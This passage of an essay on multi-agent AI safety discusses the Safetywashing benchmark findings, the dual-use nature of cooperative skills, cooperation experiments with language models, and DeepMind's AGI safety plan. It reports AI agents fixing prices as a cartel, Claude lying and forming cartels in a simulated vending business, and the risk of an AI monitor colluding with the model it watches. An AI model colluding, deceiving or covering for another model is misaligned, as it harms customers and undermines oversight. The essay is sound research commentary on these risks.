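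Anthropic's pricing experiment is a small example of what worried Critch. Each agent tried to earn as much as possible for its own seller, as instructed, and together they fixed prices. Christiano could fairly reply that competition law exists to prevent this. It is unclear whether a regulator could catch agents that match prices without exchanging messages.

The two also disagreed about whether making AI more reliable makes the world safer. Critch assumed companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so safety research only brings the release forward. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities, so the research also makes the released system more reliable. Suppose a company scores its negotiating agent for reliability and speed, both scores rise by a point a month, and the agent goes on sale when they add up to 150. Without safety research, it would go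 on sale with 75 for each. A method that adds 10 points of reliability brings the release forward by five months, and the agent then has 80 for reliability and 70 for speed. Neither offered evidence of how companies decide.

### What safety benchmarks measure

Critch sorted research by judgement. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to do it by measurement. Nine of the 12 researchers had posts at the non-profit Center for AI Safety. By safetywashing they meant presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. Their method had three steps:

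1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as maths and reading, and put all the tests on the same scale.
2. They found the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differed most. This sum, the capabilities score, accounted for 71 percent of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings.

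If there are no ties, the correlation is

1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and d is the gap between a model's two ranks. If four models have the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 80 percent.

The table shows some of the results. Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
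|---|---|
| QuALITY (reading long texts, used to study oversight) | 88.8% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 78.7% |
| GPQA (hard science, used to study oversight) | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena (people's votes) | 62.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

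Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so the first four benchmarks in the table track capability at least as closely as ordinary capability tests do. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks have this problem. They were especially critical of scalable oversight, where they thought many methods were really ways to raise scores on maths and question answering.

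This matters for game theory because the consensus game and Microsoft's Direct Nash Optimization both used TruthfulQA, and Microsoft also used MT-Bench. One defence is that these experiments compared the same model with and without the method. In Microsoft's smaller run, the TruthfulQA score rose sharply, while general knowledge barely changed and school maths got worse. A benchmark score can therefore track capability across models and still change independently of it when a developer changes the training.

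Ren and colleagues had considered this defence and thought it too fragile. Early researchers who studied damaged images used measures that controlled for capability, but later ones drifted back to measures that didn't. If a benchmark becomes popular, companies will be tempted to raise their scores with a bigger model.

They would prefer benchmarks with the control built in. Calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, can be measured either way. A model that is 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. Lower is better, so the score mostly rewards accuracy. A measure that compares confidence only with average accuracy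 gives both models a perfect 0. Among language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while the other measure had a 20.1 percent correlation.

None of the benchmarks in the main analysis involves several agents. But Ren and colleagues advised safety researchers to skip problems that better models will solve and work on those that will persist or get worse. By that standard, conflict and collusion are better choices than miscoordination, which Hammond and colleagues expect better models to reduce.

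### Promises, threats and punishment

The cooperative AI researchers raised the dual-use problem themselves. Dafoe and colleagues pointed out that an agent that understands what others want can also see where they are vulnerable. An agent that learns to sound honest and to spot dishonesty also learns much of what it needs to deceive. The ability to commit to an action makes both promises and threats more believable.

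Coercion can also be part of cooperation. DeepMind's Diplomacy agents kept their contracts mainly because others would punish them for cheating, and Dafoe and colleagues noted that legal contracts work similarly. They added that rivalry between groups may be a good way to teach agents to cooperate within a group, in which case the same training would teach them to fight outsiders.

They nevertheless proposed that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill usually do more good than harm. They argued mainly that gains in coercion tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both take lessons, while gains in cooperation add up. They also took the history of cells joining into organisms and tribes into states as a sign that larger cooperative groups tend to do better than small parasitic ones.

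Anthropic's staff market offers a rough check on the cancelling argument. If the stronger model's average advantages in selling ($2.68) and buying ($2.45) add, the price rises by only 23 cents when both sides upgrade. When only one side upgrades, the other loses more than $2 an item. So the argument holds up fairly well when everyone has equally good agents, but not everyone will be able to afford the same ones. The argument is also weaker for threats of destruction, where a single failure of deterrence can hurt everyone.

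Dafoe and colleagues suggested looking for skills that help cooperation more than coercion. A contract that binds both sides is one candidate, because each can refuse to sign. A one-sided commitment is riskier. For example, a driver at a junction who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other driver to wait. Other candidates are trusted mediators, reputation systems and tamper-proof hardware that can confirm what an agent observed. Dafoe and colleagues also included ordinary unenforced talk, because listeners can ignore messages that don't benefit them. That suggestion looks weak now, because listeners have to notice that the messages are harmful before they can decide to ignore them.

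Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin developed this idea, called differential progress, in a 2022 seminar that the Cooperative AI Foundation lists in *New Directions in Cooperative AI*. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) summarises their position as favouring skills that reliably improve social welfare over dangerous dual-use ones. Clifton is now a trustee of the foundation.

In the forum post *Cooperative AI*, a relative newcomer to the field accepted that its subject includes the skills needed for deception, manipulation and extortion. The post argues that others are developing those skills anyway, so the field should study them and try to favour the beneficial uses. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of doing harm, but it depends entirely on being able to favour one use over another. The foundation isn't sure how far that is possible, and it invites researchers to apply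 for funding to study the question in *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*.

### Does cooperation come with capability?

The foundation's page also distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. Recent experiments suggest that more capable models aren't necessarily more likely to cooperate.

In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a shared pot. Suppose four players have $10 each, and the organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among them. If everyone gives everything, each ends up with $20. But a dollar in the pot returns only 50 cents to the player who gave it, so a player who keeps the $10 while the others give theirs ends up with $25. According to *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models trained to reason at length were more likely to keep their money than traditional language models.

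In *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026), some capable models withheld help from other agents even though they would have lost nothing by helping, so bad incentives can't explain the results. OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times in its private reasoning, although the task involved no market. GPT-4.1-mini almost never refused to help but did badly because it wasn't skilled enough. A single score for the group would have hidden this difference, so the researchers separated unwillingness from incompetence. They acknowledged that a model's written reasoning may justify a choice without having caused it.

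The amount of history a model sees can also affect cooperation. In one of the games in *The Memory Curse* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time when it saw one earlier round and 25 percent when it saw 80. Google's Gemma-3-12B cooperated almost every time, however many rounds it saw. These figures come from three runs in which the models did not write out their reasoning, and some of GPT-OSS-20B's averages varied widely between runs.

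*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) provides the best evidence that developers can influence cooperation separately from capabilities. Leading models played competitive games in similar ways but differed 48-fold in how much they cooperated. Which company made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability did. Models that cooperated often in the prisoner's dilemma did not ask for less when bargaining, so a buyer can't assume that a cooperative model will bargain gently.

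*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that reasoning models cooperated at more similar rates than earlier models did. It also found early signs that reasoning models were better at telling apart dilemmas that only look alike. Some of the drop in cooperation may therefore come from models understanding the game better. The paper recommends standard tests of cooperation alongside those for safety and capability.

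Such tests would need to include the effects on people outside the game. When the four sellers in the earlier pricing example all keep their prices high, they are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, but their customers pay $400 more in total than they would if the goods were sold at cost. A test that added up only the players' payoffs would score the cartel as a success.

Comparisons between companies also can't show that a developer can add cooperation without adding something else. A direct test would be to train one model to cooperate, then measure how its skill at deception, threats and collusion changed. Anthropic's experience with its simulated vending business is discouraging, since training meant partly to protect Claude from exploitation also contributed to it lying and forming cartels. Rohin Shah, who leads safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin of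 80,000 Hours that a released model has to satisfy perhaps 100 constraints, and that a change made for safety has unexpected effects on the others.

Changing the rules may be easier than changing the agents. Emanuel Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, presents CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark that compares mechanisms for keeping language models cooperative in social dilemmas. An agent that cooperates because of a good contract system doesn't gain a skill at manipulation that it could use elsewhere, but it may also stop cooperating outside that system.

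### DeepMind's plan and its change of emphasis

In April 2025 DeepMind published a plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divided the dangers into four groups:

- **Misuse:** a person tells an AI system to do harm.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly does something harmful that its developer didn't intend.
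- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing it.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues left out structural risks because each tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that a developer can't create alone. They classed most of Critch's concerns about settings with many people and many AI systems as structural risks. Their examples include a gradual loss of human control over politics and the economy, but not cartels or conflicts among AI agents.

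The plan does include game theory in the form of debate, which could help to supervise a single model. Two of DeepMind's debate researchers, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Zachary Kenton, were core contributors. Shah and colleagues also warned that an AI monitor might collude with the model it watches. Allan Dafoe, first author of the cooperative AI agenda, also co-wrote the plan, so DeepMind's reason for leaving out interacting agents can't be that nobody involved had thought about them.

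The omission is easier to defend in a plan about catastrophes than in one about everyday harm. Shah and colleagues also argued that better alignment would help with structural risks, because governments could then require models to follow rules that are hard to specify exactly. This argument is close to Christiano's view that aligned systems would strengthen existing institutions.

DeepMind's emphasis shifted toward multi-agent safety over the next 14 months. Sébastien Krier, a core contributor to the plan, co-wrote *Distributional AGI Safety* in December 2025, which focused on networks of agents. In June 2026, Google DeepMind acknowledged that it had spent the past decade on individual models and that most safety evaluations still test models in isolation. Shah told MIT Technology Review that "there just isn't really a field of research for multi-agent safety yet" (Heaven, 2026, *Google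 DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start to interact*).

Shah's remark gives too little credit to the researchers, some of them at DeepMind, who had worked on cooperation since 2020. It describes safety practice more fairly, because much of that work measured how well agents cooperated rather than whether a deployed system had become less dangerous.

Shah also justified paying outsiders by saying that academics can do work that "isn't top of mind at industry labs", which supports the sceptics' claim about what companies choose to do themselves. Heaven noted that the $10 million in funding is tiny compared with the budgets of DeepMind's own research teams. The timing is also awkward, because Shah expected agents to spread through the economy in worrying numbers within a few months, but the funded projects last one or two years and could not start before the autumn.

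The money could also attract capabilities research. Ren and colleagues warned that researchers describe such work as safety research when doing so helps them win grants. A team that builds better negotiating agents could easily relabel its next paper this way, so reviewers will have to ask what risk the work would reduce.

### Where the researchers went

Karl Tuyls led DeepMind's Game Theory & Multi-Agent team and helped create DeepNash and α-Rank. According to SuperNova's speaker biography, *Karl Tuyls*, Tuyls co-founded the AI start-up H Company in April 2024, left that August, and later became a director of AI research at Meta. NeuronFeed's *Karl Tuyls* also names Julien Perolat, first author of the DeepNash paper, as a co-founder of H Company. By the end of 2025 Tuyls had moved to imec, a Belgian chip research centre, to plan the computing hardware that future AI will need.

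Yoram Bachrach worked on machine learning at Microsoft Research from 2009 to 2017 and at DeepMind from 2018 to 2024, where Bachrach's work included the seven-player equilibrium method and the contracts between Diplomacy agents. Bachrach now studies language model agents and multi-agent reasoning at Meta's lab in London. Noam Brown and Alex Wei, who had both worked on Cicero, went to OpenAI and worked on reasoning models.

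Most of these moves led to work on capabilities, as the sceptics would expect. But these are only the documented moves, and people who have built strong game-playing agents naturally get offers to build other strong agents. The moves also mean that no single company controls this knowledge. If DeepMind had stopped its negotiation research in 2024, Bachrach could still have taken what the team had learned to Meta.

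Researchers who began by studying oversight or cooperation more often took safety-related jobs. Geoffrey Irving went to the UK government's AI safety body, and Dafoe moved from Oxford to DeepMind. Thore Graepel left DeepMind for Altos Labs, which studies how to rejuvenate cells, and later returned to work on post-AGI futures.

Graepel became a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation on 2 October 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*. Eight months later, the foundation and DeepMind announced their joint funding call. His dual role gives someone who knows the research a say at both organisations, but it makes the foundation a less independent judge of whether DeepMind is doing enough.
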